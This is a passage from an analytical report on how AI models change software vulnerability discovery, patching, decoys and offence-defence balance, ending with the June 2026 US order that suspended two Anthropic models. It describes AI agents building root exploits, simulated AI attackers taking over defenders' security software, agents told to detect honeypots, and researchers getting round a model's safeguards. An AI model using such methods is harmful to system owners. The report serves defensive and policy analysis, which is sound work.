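where access is 1 if the firm had Mythos Preview that month and 0 if it didn't. The firm effect allows for the fact that Microsoft always discloses more than a maker of cheap routers, and the month effect allows for anything that affected everybody. What is left, *β*, came out at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The 13 firms had disclosed 29 flaws a month each on average, so the rise was about 36 more per firm per month.

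The increase included serious flaws, with high-impact ones up by about 150%. The flaws also appear to be new finds rather than old reports the firms had held back, because the median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The firms' own security teams went from about 4 published finds a month each to 32, which is the most direct sign that the model was finding flaws. But those internal finds account for only about a third of the increase, or two fifths on a more generous count. Outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, also reported more flaws.

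The estimate drops to about 40% when Mosk compares the 13 firms with 26 large firms outside China. One explanation is that the 26 firms were finding more flaws too, perhaps with the models on general sale. In that case Mythos Preview added less than the comparison with China suggests. But the second comparison covers only the first two months, because it had to stop in May. Some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June. The effect was also smaller in those two months in the Chinese comparison. Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures were 27% above their February level in the first month of access and 68% above it in the second, and they generally rose further after that. Some of the drop from 120% to 40% is therefore probably due to timing, though the data can't show how much.

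The bigger problem is that Anthropic chose the firms, and it picked some of the world's largest software producers, which have huge amounts of old code to search and large security teams to do it. A mid-sized company given the same model might gain much less. The Chinese firms are also a poor comparison. Even the 27 best-known ones disclosed only about five flaws a month each, and Chinese law makes vendors report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad.

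Mosk's checks answer part of this objection. The two groups did not diverge significantly before the 13 firms got the model, and he found no effect when he tested a launch date one year earlier. Leaving out Anthropic makes the estimate larger. The checks are good evidence that something affected these firms in spring 2026, and early access is the obvious candidate. They can't show what the same access would do for a hospital or a water company.

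Disclosing a flaw also doesn't necessarily stop an attack. The 13 firms together had about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months of publication, both before and after the firms got the model. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited fell, but mainly because the firms disclosed more flaws. According to Mosk, the extra flaws seem to be ones that attackers weren't using, and it is too early to know whether attackers would have used them later.

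As a side effect, the programme may help firms outside it. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than before, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They seem to have moved to code where they didn't have to compete with Mythos Preview, although part of the decline may have begun earlier.

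### Linux and Patch the Planet

Microsoft can hire people to deal with 36 more flaws a month. Most open-source projects can't, and almost every company depends on their code.

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI used a system of AI agents to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and much of the cloud. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced the results on 4 November. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, so the first agents picked out the roughly 7% that matters for security and that an ordinary user can reach. Other agents searched that code and reported 2,308 suspected flaws within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each one on a test machine and succeeded with 1,724 of them.

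The system then tried to write exploits for the most promising flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), it turned 948 of them into exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and it wrote a patch for each. The whole run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind. In June, OpenAI had reported 24 such exploits from an earlier model. The jump from 24 to 948 is not a fair measure of progress between models, because the search system and budget may also have been different.

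These are OpenAI's own figures about a product it began offering to vetted customers the day after the announcement. They have some outside support. Mozilla has patched 81 high-severity Firefox flaws found by the same model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

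The agents also made mistakes that only people caught. In an early run they reported 200 successful exploits, but 20 of these took control through a different zero-day from the intended one. That would help an attacker, but a defender who relied on the result would have patched the wrong flaw and believed the problem solved.

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, a programme for projects that lack the staff to deal with such findings. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers check what the models find before it reaches a project's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code, and then help write patches and tests. Trail of Bits says on the programme's website that accepted maintainers get a full week of an engineer's time.

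Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports the programme's first results, from June, when projects had merged 37 patches and more were on the way. More than 30 projects had joined, and the first 19 included Python, Go and curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast range of products. Some of the patches added tests or features rather than fixing flaws, so the number of fixes was still tiny compared with the number of flaws the models were finding. The tests may prove more valuable than the fixes. Engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a *fuzzing* lab for the compression library zlib. Such a lab is a set of tools that feed a program malformed input until it breaks. According to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), projects without specialist expertise could not previously do this kind of work. Once a project has such tools, it can keep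 using them on new code.

### From discovery to an installed fix

After a model finds a flaw, somebody still has to confirm it and then write, release and install a fix. Attackers can exploit the flaw until the fix is installed.

The published counts of AI-found flaws show how few had got as far as a fix.

| Flaws | When counted | Reported or confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open-source projects | June 2026 | 1,596 reported, from 23,019 findings | 97 (6%) |
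| OpenAI, Linux kernel | After 10 days, autumn 2026 | 948 exploited in tests | 61 (6%) |
| OpenAI, Firefox | November 2026 | 81 high-severity | 81 (100%) |

The Anthropic figures come from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Neither 6% figure is a final success rate, because many of the reports in both cases were only days or weeks old. Another 43 of the Linux flaws had patches waiting to go in. Firefox shows what is possible when a well-funded organisation owns the code, employs the people who repair it and can send updates straight to its users.

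#### Confirmation

By June, Anthropic had reported only 7% of its findings to the projects concerned. Some of the rest were presumably false alarms or duplicates, and somebody has to work out which. Models can probably do much of this, judging by OpenAI's tests on the Linux kernel, where agents automatically reproduced three quarters of the suspected flaws. But OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also requires a security engineer to review every report from an automated system before it goes out, so engineers' time still limits how many reports can be sent.

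#### Repair

The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software companies. Mosk's data on these flaws show that before the 13 firms had Mythos Preview, they typically took about 110 days to fix one and fixed only 28% within 90 days. They didn't get slower when their disclosures doubled, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

This is encouraging, but it covers only flaws that the firms fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said that within a month its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of them still undisclosed. The 13 firms were disclosing about 470 more flaws a month than before. At that rate, 10,000 flaws would take 21 months to disclose. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's partners included more than 40 other organisations and some of the flaws were in open-source code. Even so, it suggests a large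 backlog that the disclosure figures don't show.

#### Release

A fix often has to pass through several organisations. PHP runs roughly 70% of all websites, many of which get it from a Linux distribution or a hosting company. OpenAI and its partners spent two months on the PHP flaws. Their process gives distributors time to adapt the fix to older versions, hosting companies time to test temporary protections, and security companies time to write filters that block the attack. They also tell governments, and then a wider group of operators. Each extra recipient could leak the secret. OpenAI evidently doesn't know how long such secrecy should last, since it has asked maintainers and operators.

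If a flaw becomes public before a patch exists, users have nothing to install. *Dirty Frag* records that after the embargo on the Linux flaw Hyunwoo Kim found was broken, he published the details and working exploit code at the distributors' request, while there was still no patch. Public development creates a similar problem. When OpenAI finished its ten days of work on Linux, people were openly reporting and discussing 299 of the 948 flaws. That helps the volunteers who repair them, but also anyone who wants to exploit them first.

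This stage can be quick. Once the 13 firms' flaws were public, Linux distributions took a median of one day to ship a fix. Before Mythos Preview, however, the distributions still left about one in six unfixed after 90 days.

#### Installation

Installation is the stage with the least evidence. A vendor knows when it released a patch but often not when, or whether, a customer installed it. Mosk's data stop before installation, and there seem to be no public figures on how long users take to install fixes for AI-found flaws in particular.

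Flaws become public throughout the year, so an operator that installs patches once a week leaves a new flaw open for three or four days on average. The average is about 15 days with monthly maintenance and six months with a yearly shutdown. CrowdStrike found that attackers often strike within two days of the release of public exploit code, so even weekly patching is often too slow. OpenAI's researchers now advise assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an unpatched machine has full control of it.

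The number of patches is growing too. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 new vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to the Indian Express. Defenders don't have to install every patch, but they do have to work out which ones matter.

### Volunteers and industrial machinery

Discovery can outpace repair because it is much easier to scale up. A company can search twice as much code by renting twice as much computing power, which it can do within hours. Repair depends on people who know the software well, and a company can't quickly find another person with 20 years' experience of a project such as curl.

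The maintainers of open-source projects are often volunteers with other jobs. Suppose one of them has five hours a week for security and needs an hour to check each report. If ten reports arrive every week, the backlog grows by 260 a year, even if the maintainer spends all five hours checking reports and none on repairs. The lead developer of curl said in 2026 that security reports had doubled over the past year. Techzine describes maintainers inundated with AI-generated fixes that are mostly useless. A plausible but wrong report can also take longer to dismiss than a correct one takes to confirm.

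Sending a tested patch with each report helps a lot, which is the idea behind Patch the Planet. But a maintainer who accepts a patch has to maintain the code for years, and so has good reason to read it first. The Atlantic Council argues that efforts to find and disclose flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether a project is healthy enough to respond. Funding maintainers may therefore improve security more than running another scan.

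Operators of industrial control systems, the computers that run things like pumps, turbines and production lines, may be unable to install a fix even when it is ready. Installing it may mean stopping the plant, and a patch that makes a pump behave slightly differently could be more dangerous than the flaw. A plant that stops for maintenance once a year will wait six months on average to install a fix. That is longer than the gap of about four months between some open-weight models and the best closed ones. So even if defenders find a flaw first and the vendor repairs it the same day, attackers may have a model that can find and exploit it before the plant next shuts down.

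Faster models do little to shorten this delay, because the plant causes it. The operator can protect the old machine without changing it, for example by cutting its connection to the office network or filtering the traffic that reaches it.

### Decoys

Another way to defend an old machine without changing it is to put a trap next to it. A *honeypot* is a decoy computer, and a *honeytoken* is decoy information, such as a file called passwords.txt full of fake passwords. No employee has a reason to use either, so when someone does, the security team can be fairly sure there is an intruder.

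AI attackers seem to find these traps hard to resist. In a study that Horizon3 published in June 2026, 21 models took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Some models took it more than 90% of the time. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's summary for executives, reports that the models came from 10 providers and made 10,962 decisions in total, and that the human group was 47 professional testers.

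Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, has said that good decoys can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". His company sells security testing, and the claim is more a sales pitch than a finding. The study also scored individual decisions, so we can't tell from it how many whole attacks the decoys would have stopped.

Academic work supports the general idea of using decoys against AI attackers, but the results are mixed. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky at Ben Gurion University, showed that decoys designed for language models can lure and expose them. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites one system that kept AI agents from any real exploitation in 15 test tasks, and another that only reduced their success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare a network with decoys to an equally well-protected network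 without them, so it is often unclear how much the decoys contributed.

The weakness may not last. Some models in Horizon3's study recognised a decoy and attacked it anyway, which suggests they lacked caution more than knowledge, and attackers can instruct their agents to be cautious. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI agent that correctly identified honeypots 97% of the time when told what to look for and 19% of the time otherwise. Vapor Panda's operator was already telling agents to look for machines without CrowdStrike's software. Criminals will very likely start warning their agents about decoys too.

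Decoys would still be useful against more careful agents, because a defender can plant as many as they like. If models became only as wary as Horizon3's human testers, three decoys would catch about 75% of intruders who came across all of them (1 − 0.63³), assuming each decision was independent. If models avoided 97% of decoys, as the instructed agent did, three would catch only about 9%.

But avoiding decoys also hinders an attacking agent. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI recommended honeytokens, such as fake passwords, after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. OpenAI argued that an agent has to slow down if it can't tell whether a password is real. An agent that avoids everything suspicious will also avoid some real machines, and a defender could exploit this by making real machines look a little like traps.

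## Whether the same tool helps attack or defence more

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, and both have become faster. A company that repairs flaws twice as fast as before may still be in more danger if attackers now find them ten times as fast.

### A ratio of efforts

Scholars of international relations use the term *offence-defence balance* for how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. They usually measure it as the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's. If it takes $3 million to conquer a country that spends $1 million on its army, the ratio is 3:1. The measure also works for software. If the company with the invoice flaw spends $100,000 a year looking for flaws, and a criminal can find one it has missed for $20,000, the ratio is 1:5, which favours the criminal.

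People also use "offence-defence balance" to mean how much damage attacks do, or how much they raise the risk of conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions the value of an overall verdict, because the goal is to shift the balance towards defence whichever side it favours now. That is sensible for security policy in general, but an AI company deciding when to release a model still needs to know which side the model will help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even AI built for defence can shift the balance unpredictably.

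The answer may also change over time, with AI helping attackers more during the *transition* and defenders more in the *long run*. During the transition, both sides have the new tool, but the software in use predates it and still has its old flaws. In the long run, developers have searched their code for flaws with the tool before releasing it, and most machines run the searched version. Saxe thinks defenders may gain more from AI because there are more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check software before attackers see it. The last advantage applies mostly in the long run.

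### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. They compare defensive effort to building a wall along a border. Half a wall achieves little because invaders go round it, so a whole wall is much more than twice as useful as half.

In their model of hacking, a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them on average, and the defender enough to find *D*. The attacker ends up with a zero-day for each flaw that only the attacker has found, and the expected number is

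E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share that the defender misses. With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives attackers more zero-days. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, more searching by both helps defenders, because they have fewer flaws left to miss. A better AI tool has the same effect as more searching by both sides, so it could help attackers at first and defenders later.

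Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for ground invasions but not for missile attacks on a ship. Some missiles always slip past the interceptors, and the ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, so more missiles on both sides help the attacker. Defenders benefit in the end only if they can cover nearly every route an attack could take.

The hacking model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the period, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds even if the discoveries are related or get harder to make. The assumption about new flaws matters more, because defenders can't get close to finding every flaw if programmers add flaws faster than anyone finds them. The model also ignores the time it takes to install a fix, because it treats a flaw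 as fixed as soon as the defender finds it.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the result depends on companies investing in defence. In the 10-flaw example, if the attacker uses the new tool and finds 8 flaws while the defender carries on as before and finds 1, the attacker has 7.2 zero-days on average. An organisation that never adopts the tool never reaches the later part of the curve, which is better for defenders.

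### Whether flaws run out

Mozilla is the best-known optimist about defence. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Ozment's Cambridge dissertation provides some older support for this view. It found that the rate at which people detected vulnerabilities in OpenBSD was falling, as expected if there were fewer left to find.

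But a falling rate may only mean that people have already found most of what their current methods can find. For example, Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD in 2026. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how a search of Firefox with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws, and a later search with an early Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271. By November, GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 high-severity flaws. Some of these may be in newer code, but Firefox clearly still had undiscovered flaws in April.

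This matters for Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve because *N* is, in practice, the number of flaws findable with the tools available at the time. Suppose each side finds 5 of 10 findable flaws, and then a better model lets each find 10 but makes 100 findable. Each side's share falls from half to a tenth, and the attacker's zero-days rise from 2.5 to 9. Every large jump in capability could therefore restart the transition, even if the total number of flaws is finite.

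### How often two people find the same flaw

Defensive searching takes zero-days away from attackers only if defenders find the same flaws that attackers have. Rescorla's 2005 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* argues, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's summary, that an attacker is unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender finds, so repairing it hardly affects the attacker's supply. Studies of *rediscovery*, in which two parties independently find the same flaw, provide evidence on how likely this overlap is.

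The estimate that best supports Rescorla comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which studied a private collection of exploits gathered from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, other people had discovered about 5.7% of the flaws after one year and 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the figure for the first 90 days below 1% and the average life of an exploit in the collection at 6.9 years.

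Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher figure from bug reports. Of the more than 2,600 serious flaws they studied, 12.7% had been reported by more than one party. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352). An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it included duplicates that Google's own testing system generated.

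RAND measured how often outsiders publicly discovered flaws held in a secret collection, whose owners presumably preferred flaws that others would struggle to find. Herr and colleagues instead measured how often people who report bugs report the same ones, and some of those people use the same tools. Both studies probably underestimate rediscovery. Few people bother to report a flaw that is already public, so Herr and colleagues could mostly see only duplicates reported before the flaw became public. RAND counted only public discoveries, and Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that critics worry more about flaws that other states and criminals find and keep secret (The Intercept (2017)).

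For human searchers, a reasonable range is roughly 5 to 20%, though it mixes different periods and kinds of software. Most of the flaws a defender finds would not have deprived an attacker of anything.

### Overlap between AI searchers

Attackers and defenders who use AI to search for flaws may find more of the same ones, because many people run the same few models on the same code. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought in 2019 that the flaws found by highly optimised tools might be more correlated, and that this would favour defenders. Suppose each side finds 100 of 1,000 flaws. If their discoveries are unrelated, they share about 10, leaving the attacker with about 90 zero-days. If the defender also finds half of the attacker's 100 flaws, the attacker has only 50.

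Linux maintainers have noticed such an overlap. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who said in April that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Most were correct, and duplicates, which "never happened before", now arrived daily. In May, Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication", and new kernel documentation said that several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Secrecy does little good once several people have found a bug independently, and the documentation now requires people to report such bugs publicly (Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*).

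However, the duplicates could be due to more people searching. Ten times as many people form about a hundred times as many pairs who could find the same bug, even if any given pair is no more likely to do so than before. According to the documentation, as reported by Slashdot, most bugs reported to the security team are ordinary bugs that people have mistaken for security problems, so the overlap on serious flaws could be smaller.

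*CyberGym* (2025) ran a controlled test in which two OpenAI models searched the same open-source projects for new flaws. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both models found. If a defender had GPT-5 and an attacker had GPT-4.1, the attacker would have 3 flaws that the defender had missed. If they swapped models, the attacker would have 18. The numbers are small, but they suggest that overlap in what the models find mainly helps the side with the better model.

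The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many flaws there were to find, by the method ecologists use to estimate a fish population from two catches. If the two models searched independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the projects contained about 39 flaws that models of this kind could find (7 × 22 / 4), of which the two had found 25. The true number is probably higher, because both models would tend to find the easy flaws.

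In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models overlap in the flaws they find, using 95 known flaws that their company, AISLE, had found with AI. They told ten cheap models which files to examine and gave each four attempts. When the models also got a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws, and none found 11 others. Most of the 21 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP, while 9 of the 11 were in C, the language of much basic infrastructure. One attempt by each of four leading models together found an average of 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best single model. Defenders and attackers therefore both have reason to search with several models. The test probably exaggerates the overlap, since an AI had already found every flaw in it.

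Overlap was much lower on some of the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three other models the files containing six of these flaws, and each model had three attempts at each flaw. The models found the intended flaw in 6 of 54 attempts, and 4 of those were on the same FreeBSD flaw. They often settled early on another plausible fault in the file. The result may understate what other models can do, because each attempt had a small budget and the paper's identifiers for the Claude and Kimi models point to versions from mid-2025.

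Separate AI searches seem to find many of the same easy flaws but far fewer of the same hard ones. Defenders can therefore expect to find the easy flaws that attackers find, and vice versa, but with hard flaws much depends on who has the best model.

### A race to find and fix one flaw

When attackers and defenders find the same flaws, defenders benefit only if they can install fixes quickly. If both sides find the invoice flaw on the same day and customers take two months to install the fix, attackers can exploit the flaw for two months. A small model with invented rates illustrates how discovery and repair interact.

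Attackers find a given flaw at a rate of *a* per month and defenders at a rate of *d*. A rate of 0.1 means about a 10% chance of finding it in a month, and a rate of 1 means about a 63% chance. After defenders find the flaw, it takes *T* months to write the fix and install it. Attackers lose the race only if defenders find the flaw first, which has a probability of *d*/(*a* + *d*), and attackers then fail to find it for another *T* months, which has a probability of e^(−*aT*). The chance that attackers find it before the fix is in place is therefore

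1 − e^(−*aT*) × *d*/(*a* + *d*)

| Rate for each side, per month | Months to install a fix | Chance that attackers find it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 59% |
| 1 | 2 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 59% |

A tool that makes both attackers and defenders ten times faster at finding flaws raises the attackers' chance of success from 59% to 93%. The chance falls back to 59% if repair also becomes ten times faster, because only relative speeds matter. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) presents a more general model of breaches in which the outcome also depends on the ratio between the speeds of defence and attack.

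Defenders can't solve the problem just by finding flaws faster. With *a* = 1 and *T* = 2, even if defenders found every flaw instantly, attackers would still have an 86% chance of finding a given flaw in the two months before it was fixed. Other models that include limited repair capacity support this. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) concludes that faster discovery is not enough for defence. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that discovery can become the bottleneck once patching is fast enough.

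The rates in the table are high by historical standards. RAND's 5.7% a year is about 0.005 a month, a twentieth of the lower rate, although it excludes secret discoveries. At *a* = *d* = 0.005 and *T* = 2, a tenfold increase in both rates would raise the attackers' chance only from about 50% to 55%, because slow patching does much less harm when discovery is slow.

### Adding a head start

Now suppose defenders get the tool *h* months before attackers do. If the head start is at least as long as the time to install a fix, the attackers' chance becomes

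e^(−*d*(*h* − *T*)) × *a*/(*a* + *d*)

If it is shorter, the first formula still applies, with *T* − *h* in place of *T*. Either way, a month of head start is worth exactly as much as a month saved in installing the fix. With both rates at 1, the results are:

| Defenders' head start | Fix takes 2 months | Fix takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 99.9% |
| 4 months | 7% | 93% |
| 5 months | 2.5% | 82% |
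| 7 months | 0.3% | 18% |

A five-month head start nearly eliminates the risk for an organisation that needs two months to install a fix, but does little for one that needs six, such as a plant that shuts down once a year. The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a head start can last, and most estimates of that lag are between four and seven months. For the slow organisation, the attackers' chance of success could therefore be from 93% to 18%, depending on which estimate is right. Estimating the benefit of a head start requires knowing how quickly the organisation can patch as well as the average lag.

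A head start also helps defenders more when the tool is good. If both rates are 0.1, defenders have a five-month head start, and a fix takes two months to install, attackers have a 37% chance, because defenders have found few of the flaws by the time attackers get the tool.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using game theory, in a game where an AI company chooses when to release a model to attackers and to defenders. If both get it at once, attackers keep the advantage of not having to wait for patches. If defenders get it first, they recover some of the time that secrecy about a flaw used to give them. The conclusion depends on attackers not having an equally good model during the head start.

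### What the model leaves out

The race is over a single flaw, but programmers keep writing new ones, increasingly with AI. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that keep arriving and wait in a queue for repair. When AI quadrupled the rate at which flaws arrived and the speed of attack in this model, while defence stayed the same, exploits rose more than sixfold, from 2.06 to 13.23 per unit of time, because unrepaired flaws piled up. However, developers can search new code for flaws before releasing it, so new flaws don't always favour attackers.

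The model uses a constant search rate for attackers, but a published fix lets them find the flaw faster by comparing the patched and unpatched code, which is called patch diffing. When both rates are 1 and installation takes 0.2 months, the attackers' chance is 59%. If the published patch makes them ten times faster during those six days, their chance rises to 93%. Fast installation could therefore help much less than the first table suggests, unless customers install the fix almost immediately.

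Some systems never get the fix. For them *T* is infinite, so a head start only delays the attackers' eventual success. The average installation time doesn't show these machines. If 90% of customers install the fix within a week and 10% never do, that 10% is still open to attack years later.

A system can be exposed without suffering harm, and the harm from an intrusion depends on how long the intruder stays. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses a similar race but measures the loss as the time from compromise to repair. In this model, a defender who loses the race can still limit the damage by responding quickly.

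Finally, many attacks need no software flaw. A criminal with a stolen password can log in whether attackers or defenders find flaws first. The outcome then depends on how the network is designed and who is monitoring it. There is a little evidence on what happens when AI does both the attacking and the defending.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested attacking agents running Opus 4.6 against AI defenders on two simulated networks. The defenders had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten settings before the attack began. On the company network, the attackers won all 10 runs, and in 8 of them they took over the defenders' security software and used it to control machines. On the military network, all 10 runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The layout of the network mattered more than which of two models defended it.

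The military result may overstate how well the defenders did. Each run lasted about six hours, while in earlier work an AI attacker facing no defender needed about 48 hours to take over a military network of this kind, compared with 4 hours for a company network. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans well before the end. Even so, six hours gave the attackers little chance of finishing, so a longer test would be more convincing.

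Defenders can also deliberately slow activity on their networks, an advantage that doesn't depend on finding flaws. They can require a person to approve risky actions, so that even an agent issuing 1,500 commands an hour has to wait. They can also limit how fast data leaves the network, or lock an account after suspicious behaviour.

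## The argument that prohibition no longer works

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer. Security experts who wanted the models back argued that such bans no longer work, because attackers have other tools and only defenders obey the rules.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of vetted partners in Project Glasswing. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everybody, according to its *Redeploying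 Fable 5* (2026).

The department issued the order under export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export powers of this kind.

The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that hostile actors could misuse the models (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concern (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export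 controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, the former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter at freefable.org. It asked Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* counted more than 40 signatories that evening. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, counted 54 the next morning. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

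The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, an automated filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

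### The case against a ban

The critics' argument applies to any attempt to take a cyber-capable model away from the public. It has four premises:

- Adversaries already have equivalent tools. The signatories name OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download.
- A ban binds defenders but not attackers. Katie Moussouris, a signatory who runs the security company Luta Security, makes this claim in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Saxe adds that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where developers can watch and block them.
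- Nobody can stop the capability from spreading further. Saxe thinks this would take more cooperation than the United States and China have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. Uren calls the attempt "an unwinnable battle".
- Developers can't tell harmful use from legitimate use by its content. Uren thinks they would need to know what the user intends.

The critics conclude that a ban does more harm than good, but they don't oppose every restriction. The signatories would accept restrictions "to the minimal extent necessary", Saxe wants monitoring and rapid response to abuse, and Moussouris would keep some safeguards. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent legal process.

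### Whether adversaries have equivalent tools

The flaws that Fable 5 identified in the Amazon report were minor and already known. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify them too. Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate one exploit, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the signatories also said that other models had the same abilities.

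This is evidence about *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what other available tools already make possible. Suppose a gang with a downloaded model attacks 1,000 companies and breaks into 50. If a new model would get it into 52, releasing that model adds 2 break-ins. But if the gang can take over the whole network at only 5 companies with the old model and at 40 with the new one, the release also adds 35 takeovers, even though the two models are almost equally good at breaking in.

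Stamos similarly told Axios that Fable 5 could write proof-of-concept code for a flaw, but only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such code into fully autonomous attack chains. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask it to find every security bug. So the claim that adversaries had equivalent tools was well supported for what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which by his account could do more.

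Whether Mythos 5 added much risk depends on which other tools count as available. The signatories called models of its class "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They had a point, because GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. But GPT-5.5 is a closed American model, so the government could have restricted it too. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

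A fairer test of a ban compares the banned model with tools the government can't take away. In June, those were downloadable models such as Kimi K2.7, which could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report but, as far as public tests show, not what Mythos 5 could. Even Kimi K3, released in July, completed no Chrome exploits in AISI and CAISI's tests.

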